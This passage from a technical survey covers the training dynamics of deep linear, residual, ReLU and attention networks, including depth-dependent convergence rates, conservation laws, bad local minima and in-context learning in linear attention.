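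An example with two coefficients shows why the loss matters. Suppose a network with a single output fits a large coefficient y and a much smaller one, and each contributes a quarter of the fourth power of its error to the loss. With one layer, a gradient descent step with step size η changes an error e by ηe³. The large coefficient overshoots at the start unless η is at most 1/y². With η that small, the small coefficient improves slowly because its gradient is tiny.

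With two balanced layers, the end-to-end equation multiplies the gradient for the large coefficient by 2σ and the gradient for the small one by σ, where σ is the current value of the large coefficient. Avoiding overshoot now requires

2ησ(y − σ)² ≤ 1

for every σ between 0 and y, which allows a learning rate of up to 27/(8y³). Once the network has learned the large coefficient, the small one moves with an effective learning rate of ηy, or about 3.4/y². It therefore learns about 3.4 times as fast as it would with one layer.

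For the squared loss, the same calculation gives half the single-layer speed. As σ grows, the curvature for the large coefficient also grows, so the learning rate has to shrink. With the fourth-power loss, the gradient flattens as the error falls, which allows the larger effective step.

In some experiments by Arora, Cohen and Hazan, gradient descent on the deeper network was faster than AdaGrad and AdaDelta, two algorithms that adapt the learning rate during training. Training also sped up when they replaced the hidden layers of a nonlinear network with two-layer linear ones.

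### Depth and difficult spectra

Under gradient flow, depth can also help with the squared loss. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, prove this for data whose input coordinates vary by very different amounts. Coordinate i has variance proportional to i^{−a}, and the target has coefficient i^{−b} on it, up to a constant. Everything depends on the number

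p = (a + 2b − 1)/a,

which must be positive. When p is below 1, a large part of the target lies along inputs that vary little, and the task is difficult. For example, if the variances are 1/i² and all target coefficients are equal to 1, then p is ½.

With one layer, gradient flow learns coordinate i in a time inversely proportional to that coordinate's variance. In the example, it has learned roughly the first √t coordinates by time t, and the rest contribute a loss proportional to 1/√t. In general, the loss falls like t^{−p}.

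With more layers, training speeds up as the end-to-end matrix P grows. It is useful to introduce a second clock τ that runs at the speed

dτ/dt = ‖P‖^{2−2/L}.

Measured on this clock, the loss falls like τ^{−p} at every depth. Depth matters only for how fast the clock runs. In the example, P has about √τ entries close to 1 at clock time τ, so ‖P‖² is about √τ. More generally, ‖P‖² grows like τ^{1−p} if p is below 1. Substituting this into the equation for the clock and solving it gives

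loss ∝ t^{−pL/(1 + p(L−1))}.

If p > 1, ‖P‖ stays bounded, the clock runs at a roughly constant speed, and the loss falls like t^{−p} at every depth. At p = 1, depth changes only a logarithmic factor. The table lists the exponent of t without its minus sign.

| Task exponent p | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 10 | Very large L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1 |
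| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For p = 0.5, reducing the loss a hundredfold requires multiplying the training time by 10,000 with one layer, 1,000 with two, and about 160 with ten.

#### Conditions on the exponents

The theorem concerns single-output networks trained by gradient flow on the full data distribution, with hidden widths that grow in proportion to the number of input coordinates. The starting weights are very small, and Watanabe and colleagues measure training time only after the network has left the plateau near zero. For deep networks, that plateau can last far longer than the rest of training, so the better exponent does not mean that the whole run is shorter.

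The paper also proves the same exponents for difficult tasks with a standard random start, where there is no plateau to subtract. The layers then have to outgrow their initial size, which requires an enormous number of input coordinates when the network is deep. In the example with equal target coefficients and 8,192 coordinates, the theory's estimate is that a layer's scale can grow about threefold with four layers and about 1.6-fold with ten. In the paper's simulations, the measured exponents approached the predicted ones as the number of coordinates increased, but more slowly for deeper networks.

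The advantage also depends on measuring training in gradient-flow time rather than steps. The factor ‖P‖^{2−2/L} that makes τ advance faster also increases the sharpness, so the largest stable learning rate falls by the same factor. A step at that learning rate therefore advances τ by at most about a constant, as in a single layer. By this estimate, a deep network trained at its stability limit needs about as many steps as a single layer to reach a given loss, up to a constant that depends on L. Depth saves steps when both networks use the same small learning rate. Watanabe and colleagues leave the analysis of discrete steps open.

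The researchers' experiments also support the theory on less artificial data. They built a regression task from CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images, and estimated its p at about 0.48. With standard starting weights, deeper linear networks reduced the loss faster, and the loss curves for different depths nearly coincided when plotted against τ. In networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, greater depth gave a lower loss late in training for p = 0.6 but no consistent advantage for p = 1.4.

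#### A disagreement about deeper networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, had predicted that for difficult tasks the exponent is 2p/(1 + p) for every network with at least two layers. This equals the formula of Watanabe and colleagues at L = 2, but it doesn't improve with more layers. For p = 0.5 and ten layers, Bordelon and Pehlevan's formula gives 0.67, while Watanabe and colleagues' gives 0.91.

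Watanabe and colleagues attribute the difference to Bordelon and Pehlevan's use of the two-layer relation between training speed and layer growth. In a deeper network, the speed involves products of several growing layers, so it rises more steeply as they grow.

The two papers study somewhat different settings. Bordelon and Pehlevan use an approximate theory for very wide networks trained on fresh random batches. In their simulations on a difficult task, the deep network learned faster than a linear model would, but both formulas predict this. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the exponent improves with depth for gradient flow under their conditions.

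### Where the skip connections go

Most of the near-identity networks above have a skip connection, or shortcut, around every layer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ANCRe*, compare two ways of placing a single shortcut in a three-layer network:

- around the first layer, which gives P = W_3W_2(I + W_1)
- around the first two layers, which gives P = W_3(I + W_2W_1)

All trainable weights start small. The authors prove that with the shortcut around two layers, gradient flow reduces the loss at least as fast as e^{−2(1−λ)²t}, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the size of the initial weights. With the shortcut around one layer, they prove that the loss in some cases falls no faster than 1/t². They call this an exponential gap between the two layouts.

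The fast layout resembles the start with a zero last layer. The gradient for W_3 is the error multiplied by (I + W_2W_1)ᵀ, which begins close to the identity. The proof that W_2W_1 stays small throughout training requires very small initial weights, with norms of about a millionth or less if λ is ½ and the initial loss is 1. W_3 then fits almost the whole target by itself, so the network behaves much like a single layer and trains quickly.

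The lower bound for the other layout comes from a specially constructed example. All the matrices are diagonal, and the target has a singular value of zero. In the corresponding direction, W_2 and W_3 start with the same small positive value, and training has to shrink their product back to zero. If a is the entry of P in this direction, the proof gives

a(t) ≥ a(0)/(1 + 3a(0)t).

If W_1 starts at zero and the other two values are 0.1, then a starts at 0.01 and contributes only 0.00005 to the loss. The theorem shows that this small remainder disappears slowly, but not that the layout is slow for invertible targets or for typical random starts. The result extends to deeper networks with a shortcut around either the first layer or all layers except the last.

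In simulations with three layers, the usual layout with one shortcut per layer trained faster than a network with no shortcuts, but slower than either layout with a single shortcut. With four layers, adding a second shortcut helped only in some positions. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose learning the layout during training. Their network includes every possible shortcut, and the weights of those entering each layer add up to 1. In LLaMA language models with up to a billion parameters, this method reached the same prediction quality as the standard layout in 34% fewer iterations on average. The experiment supports the method but doesn't test the theorem, because these models have nonlinear layers and many more connections.

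### Growing width and depth together

For plain Gaussian networks, the ratio of depth to width decides whether training gets started. In residual networks with suitably scaled layers, this ratio stops mattering once both numbers are large. The relevant layers have the form

W_j = I + N_j/√L,

where N_j is an n × n matrix whose entries start as independent Gaussians with variance 1/n. This is the near-identity start with noise of order 1/√L.

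Soufiane Hayou and Greg Yang showed earlier that the width and depth limits of such networks commute at initialisation, meaning the output approaches the same limit whether width grows first, depth grows first or both grow together. Training complicates the proof because each layer's update depends on all the others, so the layers are no longer independent. In *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, Zhang and Hayou (2026) extend the result to any fixed number of training steps. They train only the layers between the input and output layers.

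After one step on a single example with input x and desired output y, the limit is

η y (‖x‖²/d) e,

where d is the number of input coordinates and e is 2.718.... The factor e appears because each layer increases the average squared length of the signal by a factor of 1 + 1/L. The signal travelling forward to a layer and the gradient travelling back to it pass through almost all L layers between them, so their combined growth is close to (1 + 1/L)^L.

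#### Rare starts with huge gradients

This convergence is in probability, meaning that large deviations from the limit become less likely. But at any fixed width, the mean square of the output after a single step grows to infinity with depth. In very rare initialisations, the same entry is unusually large in every layer, which makes the gradient enormous, and the resulting update multiplies through all L layers. The probability of such an initialisation shrinks like e^{−cL²}, but the square of the output grows faster than this probability shrinks. Shamir's scalar chains show a milder version of this at initialisation, where rare large products keep the mean square at 1 while typical products shrink towards zero.

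Gradient clipping, which shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size, removes the problem. Zhang and Hayou then prove that the root-mean-square distance from the limit after T steps is at most

C_T (n^{−1/2} + L^{−1/2}).

In the experiments, the width error shrank at the predicted rate, while the depth error shrank faster, roughly as 1/L. The constant C_T may grow with T, so the theorem doesn't cover training to convergence.

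#### Training time in the joint limit

The joint limit implies that, for a given learning rate, making a large network deeper or wider hardly changes its output after a fixed number of steps. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the best learning rate also stayed about the same as they added layers, provided each random matrix was multiplied by 1/√L. Without this factor, the best learning rate shifted by several orders of magnitude.

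Width can also slow training if the network is scaled differently. In the neural tangent parameterisation, a wider network changes its internal representation less per step and approaches a model that is linear in its weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the best learning rate then rises with width, and that wider networks can train more slowly if the learning rate stays fixed. In μP, the scaling that Zhang and Hayou also use, the layers' representations change at the same pace at every width, and wider networks train faster.

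In Zhang and Hayou's network, a training step changes each W_j by a matrix of norm about 1/L. After a fixed number of steps, each layer has moved only by order 1/L, which is too little to remove its initial noise of order 1/√L. As in Marion and Chizat's theorem, this noise keeps the trained layers from being identity-like in the strict sense.

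## What nonlinear activations change

Most results so far rely on four properties of deep linear networks:

- The output depends on the layers only through their product P.
- The loss is convex in P, and P can be any matrix unless a hidden layer is too narrow.
- Gradient flow conserves the full matrix D_j = W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ for neighbouring layers.
- Any invertible change of basis between two layers leaves the function unchanged.

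None of the results for deep linear networks holds in full once there is an activation function between the layers. Part of the conservation law and a few changes of basis still apply, and many nonlinear targets still have solutions near the identity. But bad local minima appear, and the convergence theorems need new conditions.

### The product no longer determines the function

For any one input, ReLU amounts to multiplying the hidden vector by a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, with a zero wherever the vector's entry is negative. Different inputs can activate different hidden units, so no single matrix describes the network for all inputs.

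In the two-number network with layers v and w, input 1 and target 1, adding a ReLU between the layers makes the output w · max(v, 0). The weights (1, 1) still fit the target, but (−1, −1), which have the same product, now give the output 0. Training also fails from more starting points. If v starts negative, both gradients are zero and the weights never move. If v starts positive and w starts negative with a larger magnitude, v falls to zero and training stops there. These cases cover five eighths of all directions from the origin. Without the ReLU, gradient flow fails only on a line of starting points.

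The squared loss is still convex in the network's outputs, but the functions that a network of fixed size can compute no longer form a convex set. For a general input x, the weights (1, 1) compute max(x, 0) and the weights (−1, −1) compute min(x, 0). The average of these two functions is x/2, which a ReLU network can compute only with a second hidden unit. A straight path towards a better function can therefore pass through functions that the network cannot compute.

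A ReLU network without bias terms still has the plateau around zero because, as in a linear network, multiplying the weights in all L layers by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L.

### Balance at each hidden unit

Du and colleagues show which part of the conservation law holds for ReLU networks. At each hidden unit, gradient flow conserves the difference between the sum of the squared outgoing weights and the sum of the squared incoming weights. The reason is a scaling property. If the incoming weights of a ReLU unit grow by 1%, its output grows by 1%, which affects the loss exactly as if the outgoing weights had grown by 1%. Therefore

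w_in · ∂ℓ/∂w_in = w_out · ∂ℓ/∂w_out.

Under gradient flow, the left side is −½ times the rate of change of ‖w_in‖², and the right side is −½ times that of ‖w_out‖², so ‖w_in‖² − ‖w_out‖² stays constant. The same proof covers leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative entries by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, but not tanh or the sigmoid, because multiplying their input by a positive constant does not generally multiply their output by the same constant.

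These conserved numbers are the diagonal entries of D_j, and the other entries can change. For example, a ReLU network might have two hidden units with incoming weights 1 and −1, outgoing weights 1 and 1, a single input of 1 and a target of 0. Only the first unit is active, so its two weights shrink towards zero together while the second unit's weights stay fixed. Both diagonal entries of D_1 stay at zero, but the off-diagonal entry falls from 2 towards 0. For a hidden layer of width 100, D_j has 5,050 distinct entries, and the ReLU network conserves only the 100 on the diagonal.

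Balance at each unit constrains the layers much less than full balance does. In a linear network, balanced neighbouring layers have the same singular values. If W_2 is the identity and both rows of W_1 are (1, 0), each hidden unit is balanced, yet W_2 has singular values 1 and 1 while W_1 has √2 and 0. A small random start therefore still keeps the overall sizes of ReLU layers similar, but it no longer forces invertible layers in a deep network to be close to rotations.

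Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that two-layer ReLU networks have no conservation laws beyond the known ones, so no undiscovered law replaces those lost with nonlinear activations. They also prove that a residual block has the same laws as the block without its skip connection. Each hidden unit therefore stays balanced in a block that computes x + W_2 ReLU(W_1x). According to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026), Marcotte et al. also prove that no law involves only the two weight matrices on either side of a skip connection. The last matrix of one block and the first matrix of the next can therefore drift apart in size.

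### Fewer changes of basis

With an activation function φ between two layers, a change of basis G leaves the network's function unchanged only if φ(Gz) = Gφ(z) for every hidden vector z. Rotations generally don't satisfy this condition. For example, a quarter-turn sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which ReLU maps to (0, 1), but applying ReLU first and then the quarter-turn gives (−1, 1). For ReLU, the only changes of basis that satisfy the condition are permutations of the hidden units and positive rescalings of each unit.

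Skip connections reduce the freedom further. Jeong and colleagues consider layers that compute h + φ(W_jh), with an input matrix before them and an output matrix after them. The skip connection carries h unchanged from one layer to the next, so any rescaling must be the same at every layer. With 16 layers of width 256, a linear network has 15 × 256² = 983,040 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. The residual ReLU network has at most 256 such directions, and the residual tanh network has none.

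In a linear network, rotating the hidden bases can take the layers far from the identity without changing the loss curve. Nonlinear activations remove this ambiguity in a residual network, because rotating one layer's hidden basis relative to the next then changes the function and can change the loss.

### A bad local minimum with three examples

In a deep linear network with squared loss, every local minimum is global. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) shows that this can fail with ReLU activations. Its counterexample has two inputs, two hidden units, one output and three training examples, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

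| Input | Target | Output at the bad minimum | Hidden units at the global minimum | Output at the global minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/3 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | 1/3 | (1, 0) | 1 |

At the global minimum, W_1 has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 1), W_2 is (1, −2), and the loss is zero. At the bad minimum, every entry of W_1 is ¼ and W_2 is (2/3, 2/3). Both hidden units then receive ¼ for every example, so the output is always 1/3 and the loss is ½(1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9) = 1/3.

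The second point is a local minimum because both units are active on all three examples. As long as each entry of W_1 changes by less than ¼, both units stay active and the network is a linear function on the data. No linear function has a loss below 1/3, because the third input is the average of the other two. The loss therefore cannot decrease within this region, whatever the output weights are.

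A linear network with the same weights would be at the global minimum of its loss. The activation function adds better solutions elsewhere, but these weights remain a local minimum.

This happens for almost any data. Yun and colleagues prove that a network with one output, bias terms and one hidden layer of at least two ReLU units has infinitely many local minima where the loss equals that of the best linear model. They assume only that the inputs are distinct and that no linear model with a bias term fits the data perfectly. The theorem also holds for barely nonlinear activations, with slope 1 for negative inputs and 1 + ε for positive ones. For ε = 0.01, their construction still fits the three examples exactly, but it needs output weights of −101. With the same data, networks with tanh or sigmoid activations also have a bad local minimum.

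The theorem does not establish how often gradient descent ends at these minima. Yun and colleagues also cite a result for networks with at least as many hidden units as examples. In such a network, a path along which the loss never rises leads from any point, including these minima, to a global minimum, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it.

### Learning a linear function with ReLU

If the target is itself linear, the theorem of Yun and colleagues does not apply. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, study this case with Gaussian inputs and the target a·x, where a is a fixed vector. Their network has two hidden units,

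f(x) = v_1 ReLU(w_1·x) − v_2 ReLU(w_2·x).

The two-unit ReLU network v_1ReLU(w_1·x) − v_2ReLU(w_2·x) can represent the linear target a·x because a·x = ReLU(a·x) − ReLU(−a·x). The global minima with positive v_1 and v_2 have v_1w_1 = a and v_2w_2 = −a.

All other critical points with positive v_1 and v_2 are non-strict saddles. They satisfy v_1w_1 = (c + 1)a and v_2w_2 = ca, where c is either positive or below −1. For c = 1, the output is 2 ReLU(a·x) − ReLU(a·x) = ReLU(a·x), which is exactly right when a·x is positive. When a·x is negative, both units are inactive, so the network wrongly outputs zero and the units receive no gradient. The loss is ¼‖a‖², half of what it is when the output is always zero. With ReLU, non-strict saddles therefore appear in a two-layer network, whereas linear networks have them only with three or more layers.

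Tinaz and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a small random start avoids these saddles if the number of examples is at least a constant times the number of inputs d, the learning rate is small enough, and v_1 and v_2 start positive, so that the two units contribute with opposite signs. With probability at least 1 − Ce^{−cd}, for positive constants C and c, the hidden weights first turn towards a and −a while they are still small, then both layers grow, and finally the error shrinks at a linear rate. When the initial weights are smaller, the time before this last phase grows only logarithmically, as in a two-layer linear network.

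The condition on the signs matters. In their experiments with two hidden units and random signs, training got stuck only when both output weights began with the same sign, which happens half the time. The balance at each unit helps explain this. If an output weight starts at least as large in magnitude as the norm of its incoming weights, gradient flow cannot change its sign, because it could reach zero only if all the incoming weights did too. Two units with positive output weights never produce a negative output, so they cannot fit a linear target.

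More units make this failure rare. With ten units, the chance that all output weights start with the same sign is about 0.2%. In runs with four units, no single unit aligned with a or −a, but the units with positive output weights together recovered a, and those with negative output weights together recovered −a. Tinaz and colleagues leave the proof for more than two units to future work.

### Smooth maps made of near-identity layers

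The existence theorem for linear targets has a close nonlinear counterpart. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two points. For the linear map x ↦ Ax, this constant is the spectral norm ‖A‖, so the natural measure of a nonlinear layer h's distance from the identity is the Lipschitz constant of the map x ↦ h(x) − x.

*Representing smooth functions as compositions of near-identity functions* considers a smooth invertible map h on a ball, with a Lipschitz inverse. If the derivative of h has a positive determinant at some point, then for every m, h is exactly a composition of m functions whose distances from the identity are of order (log m)/m. The determinant condition is necessary for the same reason as in the linear case, and the bound is worse than the linear one only by the factor log m.

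The proof first splits off the derivative of h at one point, a matrix to which the linear theorem applies. What remains is a map with h(0) = 0 whose derivative at zero is the identity. Such a map looks more and more like the identity as one zooms in on zero. The function

g_a(x) = h(ax)/a

describes the view at zoom level a. It equals h for a = 1 and approaches the identity as a tends to zero. Choose levels 0 < a_1 < ... < a_m = 1, let the first layer be g_{a_1}, and let each later layer undo the view at the previous level and apply the next one. The intermediate steps cancel, and the composition is h.

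One example is h(x) = sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2 for x between −1 and 1. With well-chosen levels, every layer lies within 0.044 of the identity when there are ten layers and within 0.0043 when there are a hundred, and the logarithm is unnecessary in this example.

#### Critical points in functions and in weights

The paper also extends the result of Hardt and Ma that critical points near the identity are global minima. Suppose each layer lies within ε < 1 of the identity, and let h* be the function with the lowest possible loss Q*. If the network computes h with loss Q, some change of unit size to any one layer lowers the loss at a rate of at least

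(1 − ε)^{m−1}(Q − Q*)/‖h − h*‖.

The size of a function h here is the largest ratio of ‖h(x)‖ to ‖x‖. Layers this close to the identity are invertible, so one can find a change to a layer that would move the final output straight towards h*. If no change to a layer lowers the loss to first order, the loss is already minimal.

The argument assumes that a layer can change by any function. In a linear residual network, adjusting the entries of A_j can produce any linear change, which is all that a linear target requires. Adjusting the weights of a nonlinear layer produces a narrower range of changes. For example, a layer that computes x + A tanh(Bx) is the identity when A and B are both zero. Changing A alone then has no effect because tanh(0) = 0, and changing B alone has no effect because A is zero. If every layer is in this state, the network computes the identity and all gradients vanish,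 whatever the target. The paper proves that such a suboptimal critical point exists even for data that another network of the same size, with layers near the identity, fits perfectly.

This critical point is a saddle, like the all-zero point of a linear residual network with two or more layers per shortcut. So the theorem about functions rules out obstacles from composing the layers, but not obstacles from the weights inside each layer. The paper suggests that wide layers reduce the obstacles from the weights because they can change in more directions, but it proves this only for layers that can grow as needed.

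### Very deep and very wide residual networks

In *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets*, Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024) study nonlinear residual networks in the limit of infinitely many layers, where each layer adds an infinitesimal correction computed by a hidden layer of any width. They prove that gradient flow converges to a global minimum if each layer has enough hidden units, suitably spread out, and the initial loss is small enough.

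Training finishes before the weights leave the region where the gradient is steep, as in the proof by Bartlett and colleagues for linear targets close to the identity. In an earlier model, Barboni and colleagues trained only the outer weights of each layer, so the correction depended linearly on the trained weights, and they found no bad critical points. When the inner weights are trained too, saddles can appear if the hidden units are not varied enough. Barboni and colleagues also cite the failures in linear networks as a reason not to assume convergence without conditions.

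Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, do not assume that the initial loss is small, but they study networks with one hidden layer and infinitely many units. The output is then an average over the distribution of the units' weights, which is linear in that distribution. The squared loss is therefore convex in the distribution, whereas the loss of a finite ReLU network is not convex in its weights. For activations such as tanh and the sigmoid, and under further technical conditions, they prove that if gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. The initial distribution must cover the entire space of weights. Some units then start in regions where their weights would keep growing if gradient flow came near a worse limit, so it cannot converge to one.

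With nonlinear activations, we still have to assume that gradient flow converges. For linear networks with three or more layers, Bah and colleagues proved that it converges, but not that it reaches a global minimum.

#### Large networks over a fixed number of steps

Another result concerns whether finite networks behave like the infinite ones. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, study L layers that compute

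h + (1/(ML)) V φ(Uᵀh/D),

where D is the length of the vector h and M the number of hidden units in the layer. After a fixed number of training steps, the outputs and hidden vectors differ from those of the limiting model by at most a constant times

1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D,

with high probability. The theorem requires clipped gradients, an activation function with bounded derivatives up to order five, and both D and log L to be at most proportional to M. It therefore covers smooth approximations of ReLU but not ReLU itself. The constant grows faster than exponentially with the number of steps, so the theorem cannot show that training reaches a global minimum.

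Convergence to the limit is slow. With the best shape for each number of weights, halving the bound takes 64 times as many weights. In experiments with 50 layers and 15 training steps, the error in the hidden vectors depended on D and M as predicted, but the error in the output shrank faster than the theorem guarantees.

The scaling also places the layers near the identity. Each layer's correction has a Lipschitz constant of order 1/L at the start, and a rough estimate of the update sizes suggests that it is still of order 1/L after a fixed number of steps. In Zhang and Hayou's linear networks, by contrast, the initial noise was of order 1/√L.

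### What trained networks look like

The theorems do not show whether ordinary training produces layers that resemble those of an identity-like solution. Li and Papyan (2024) measured this in image classifiers in *Residual Alignment*. For each residual block i, they computed the matrix J_i, the derivative of the block's correction with respect to its input. J_i corresponds to A_j in a linear residual network.

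After training, the main singular vectors of these matrices were aligned across blocks, pointing in similar directions, but they were not aligned at the start. In fully connected networks, each J_i had at most as many large singular values as there were classes. The alignment disappeared when Li and Papyan removed the skip connections. They used 8 blocks for this comparison because networks with 16 blocks and no skip connections failed to train.

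The largest singular value of J_i was smaller in later blocks. In a 16-block network trained on CIFAR-10 images, its reciprocal grew by 0.992 per block after the fifth. This is consistent with the hidden vector moving along a line in equal steps, since after i steps, one further step is 1/i of the vector's length. An identity-like solution instead requires every layer, including the early ones, to differ from the identity by at most a constant divided by the total depth L.

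To explain the alignment, Li and Papyan analyse a linear residual network with a penalty on the squared size of each J_i. For two classes, they prove that at least one global minimum has aligned matrices J_i of rank one with equal singular values, but they do not prove that training reaches it. The penalty also matters in practice, as the large weight decay used in the experiments strengthened the alignment.

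#### How the activation keeps layers aligned

Jeong and colleagues trained networks with 16 layers of width 256 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and compared the main input direction of each W_j (its first right singular vector) with that of the next layer. The table gives the average absolute cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0.05 for random ones. This average measures whether neighbouring corrections act on the same direction, but not how large they are.

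| Network | Alignment of neighbouring layers |
|---|---|
| Skip connections and ReLU | 0.959 |
| Skip connections and leaky ReLU, negative slope 0.1 | 0.911 |
| Skip connections and leaky ReLU, negative slope 0.5 | 0.532 |
| Skip connections and leaky ReLU, negative slope 0.9 | 0.265 |
| Skip connections, no activation | 0.257 |
| ReLU, no skip connections | 0.360 |
| Neither | 0.041 |

The linear residual network's gradients, summed over training, had an alignment of 0.851, but its weights did not retain this alignment. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the many directions in which a linear network's weights can move without changing its function. Exact gradients have no component along these directions, but the Adam optimiser adds such components by rescaling each weight's gradient separately, and nothing pushes the weights back.

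In a linear residual network with very small initial weights, the alignment reached 0.99 after one pass through the data and fell to about 0.19 by the fifteenth. When the researchers removed the function-preserving part of every update, the alignment stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 over the same period. These runs used a single random seed.

A further control separates the effect of nonlinearity from the effect of losing rotation freedom. It uses an activation function that changes only the length of the hidden vector, so the function is nonlinear but commutes with every rotation. The alignment with this activation was 0.435, less than half the value for ReLU.

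Adam's drift may be only part of the explanation, because the order of the configurations was the same under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whose updates are sums of gradients. With that optimiser, the random initial weights can also make the alignment hard to detect if training changes them too little. In a ReLU network trained with deliberately small updates, the alignment was 0.047 with standard initial weights and 0.958 with much smaller ones.

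## What attention changes

Attention mixes the vectors at different positions of a sequence, in proportions that depend on the input, whereas an activation function acts on each hidden vector separately. One conservation law of linear networks still holds exactly with attention, and theorists can still describe the whole course of training for some simplified forms of it. But the loss can have bad local minima, and the known convergence theorems cover only models much simpler than the transformer, the architecture that stacks attention layers in language models.

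### One attention head

A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a vector x_i. An attention head has four trainable matrices. Three of them turn each token into a query W_Qx_i, a key W_Kx_i and a value W_Vx_i. The score of token j for token i is the inner product of i's query and j's key,

s_ij = (W_Qx_i)ᵀ(W_Kx_j) = x_iᵀMx_j, with M = W_QᵀW_K.

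The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

a_ij = e^{s_ij} / Σ_k e^{s_ik}.

The head averages the tokens with these weights, then applies the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O, so its output for token i is W_OW_V Σ_j a_ijx_j. A layer usually adds the outputs of several heads to x_i through a skip connection.

The loss depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product M, just as a linear network's loss depends on two adjacent layers only through theirs. By the same cancellation, gradient flow conserves W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ. The softmax affects only the gradient with respect to M, and the terms containing that gradient cancel. The value and output matrices also affect the loss only through their product, so gradient flow conserves W_OᵀW_O − W_VW_Vᵀ.

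Attention preserves more of the linear network's conservation law than ReLU does. For a head with 64-dimensional queries and keys, W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ has 2,080 distinct entries, and gradient flow conserves all of them. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, for a single head with full-rank weights, every conserved quantity is locally a function of this matrix and the matching difference for the value and output weights. With several heads, each head conserves its own two matrices, but they left open whether further laws exist.

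In some language models, several query matrices share one key matrix. The conserved matrix is then the sum of W_QW_Qᵀ over the heads that share the key matrix, minus W_KW_Kᵀ. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) describes a test of the laws for both shared and separate key matrices in a six-layer language model trained with stochastic gradient descent. The test omits gradient clipping, which could break the laws, but finite steps still break them slightly, as in linear networks.

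### A bad minimum with two weights

The loss of a linear network is convex in the end-to-end matrix P, but with softmax attention the loss need not be convex in M. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose values are 1 and 0, so its output is the weight on the first token. Let the query and key weights be single numbers q and k, with m = qk. The first token's score minus the second's is cm, where c depends on the input, so the output is 1/(1 + e^{−cm}).

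If one training example has c = 10 and target 0.1, and another has c = 1 and target 0.9, the loss (half the sum of the squared errors) has its global minimum at m ≈ −0.16, where it is about 0.10. It also has a local minimum at m ≈ 2.2, where it is about 0.41. At the local minimum, the first example's output is almost exactly 1 and its gradient is nearly zero, so the second example alone determines m.

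Gradient flow from q = k = 1 ends at the bad minimum. From q = k = 0.1, m falls to zero and stays there, because q and k remain equal and their product cannot become negative. From q = 0.1 and k = 0.12, q passes through zero and the head reaches the global minimum.

A minimum may also fail to exist. If the only target is 1, the loss approaches zero as m grows without bound but never reaches it. Bah and colleagues proved that the layers stay bounded for linear networks with squared loss, but this example shows that their result does not extend to this setting.

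The map that a head applies also changes with the input. Once the weights a_ij are fixed, the output is linear in the tokens, but a different text produces different weights. A stack of attention layers therefore has no end-to-end matrix whose singular values one could track through training. Linear attention removes the softmax and sets the weights to s_ij/N for N tokens, but the map is still nonlinear, since doubling every token vector multiplies the output by eight.

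### Regression inside the input

Language models can learn a new task from examples in their input without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) study the simplest version, a training problem that theorists can nearly solve for linear attention. Each input contains N pairs (x_n, y_n) with y_n = wᵀx_n, followed by a vector x_q, and the model has to predict wᵀx_q. The vector w is new in every sequence, so memorising it doesn't help.

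Let β = (1/N) Σ y_nx_n. Some of the weights are unnecessary for this task, and if they start at zero they stay there. The prediction is then

Σ_i v_i βᵀU_ix_q,

where head i contributes a number v_i and a D × D matrix U_i, the part of its query–key product that matters here.

#### Key and query merged

Many theoretical papers train U_i directly, as one matrix. The model is then an ordinary two-layer linear network with a single output, and its inputs are the D² products of an entry of β and an entry of x_q. Its critical points are the saddle at zero and the global minima, so when training starts from small weights, the loss stays on one plateau and then drops once. Zhang, Singh and colleagues point out that existing convergence proofs for linear networks apply directly. For long contexts, the trained model computes the least-squares prediction from the examples in its input.

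#### Key and query separate

Practical transformers train the key and query matrices separately. In the simplest case, U_i = k_iq_iᵀ for two vectors k_i and q_i, so each head multiplies three trainable factors. The model's critical points now correspond to 2^D different functions, one for each subset of the D eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix. With small initial weights, training visits only D + 1 of these functions, as the model learns the eigenvectors in decreasing order of their eigenvalues, using one head for each.

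The table shows the values the paper's formulas give for one of its experiments, with D = 4 and N = 31. The simulated loss curves plateaued at the predicted heights.

| Eigenvalue just learned | Loss, N = 31 | Loss, very long context | Time to learn it, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | – |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0 | 16 |

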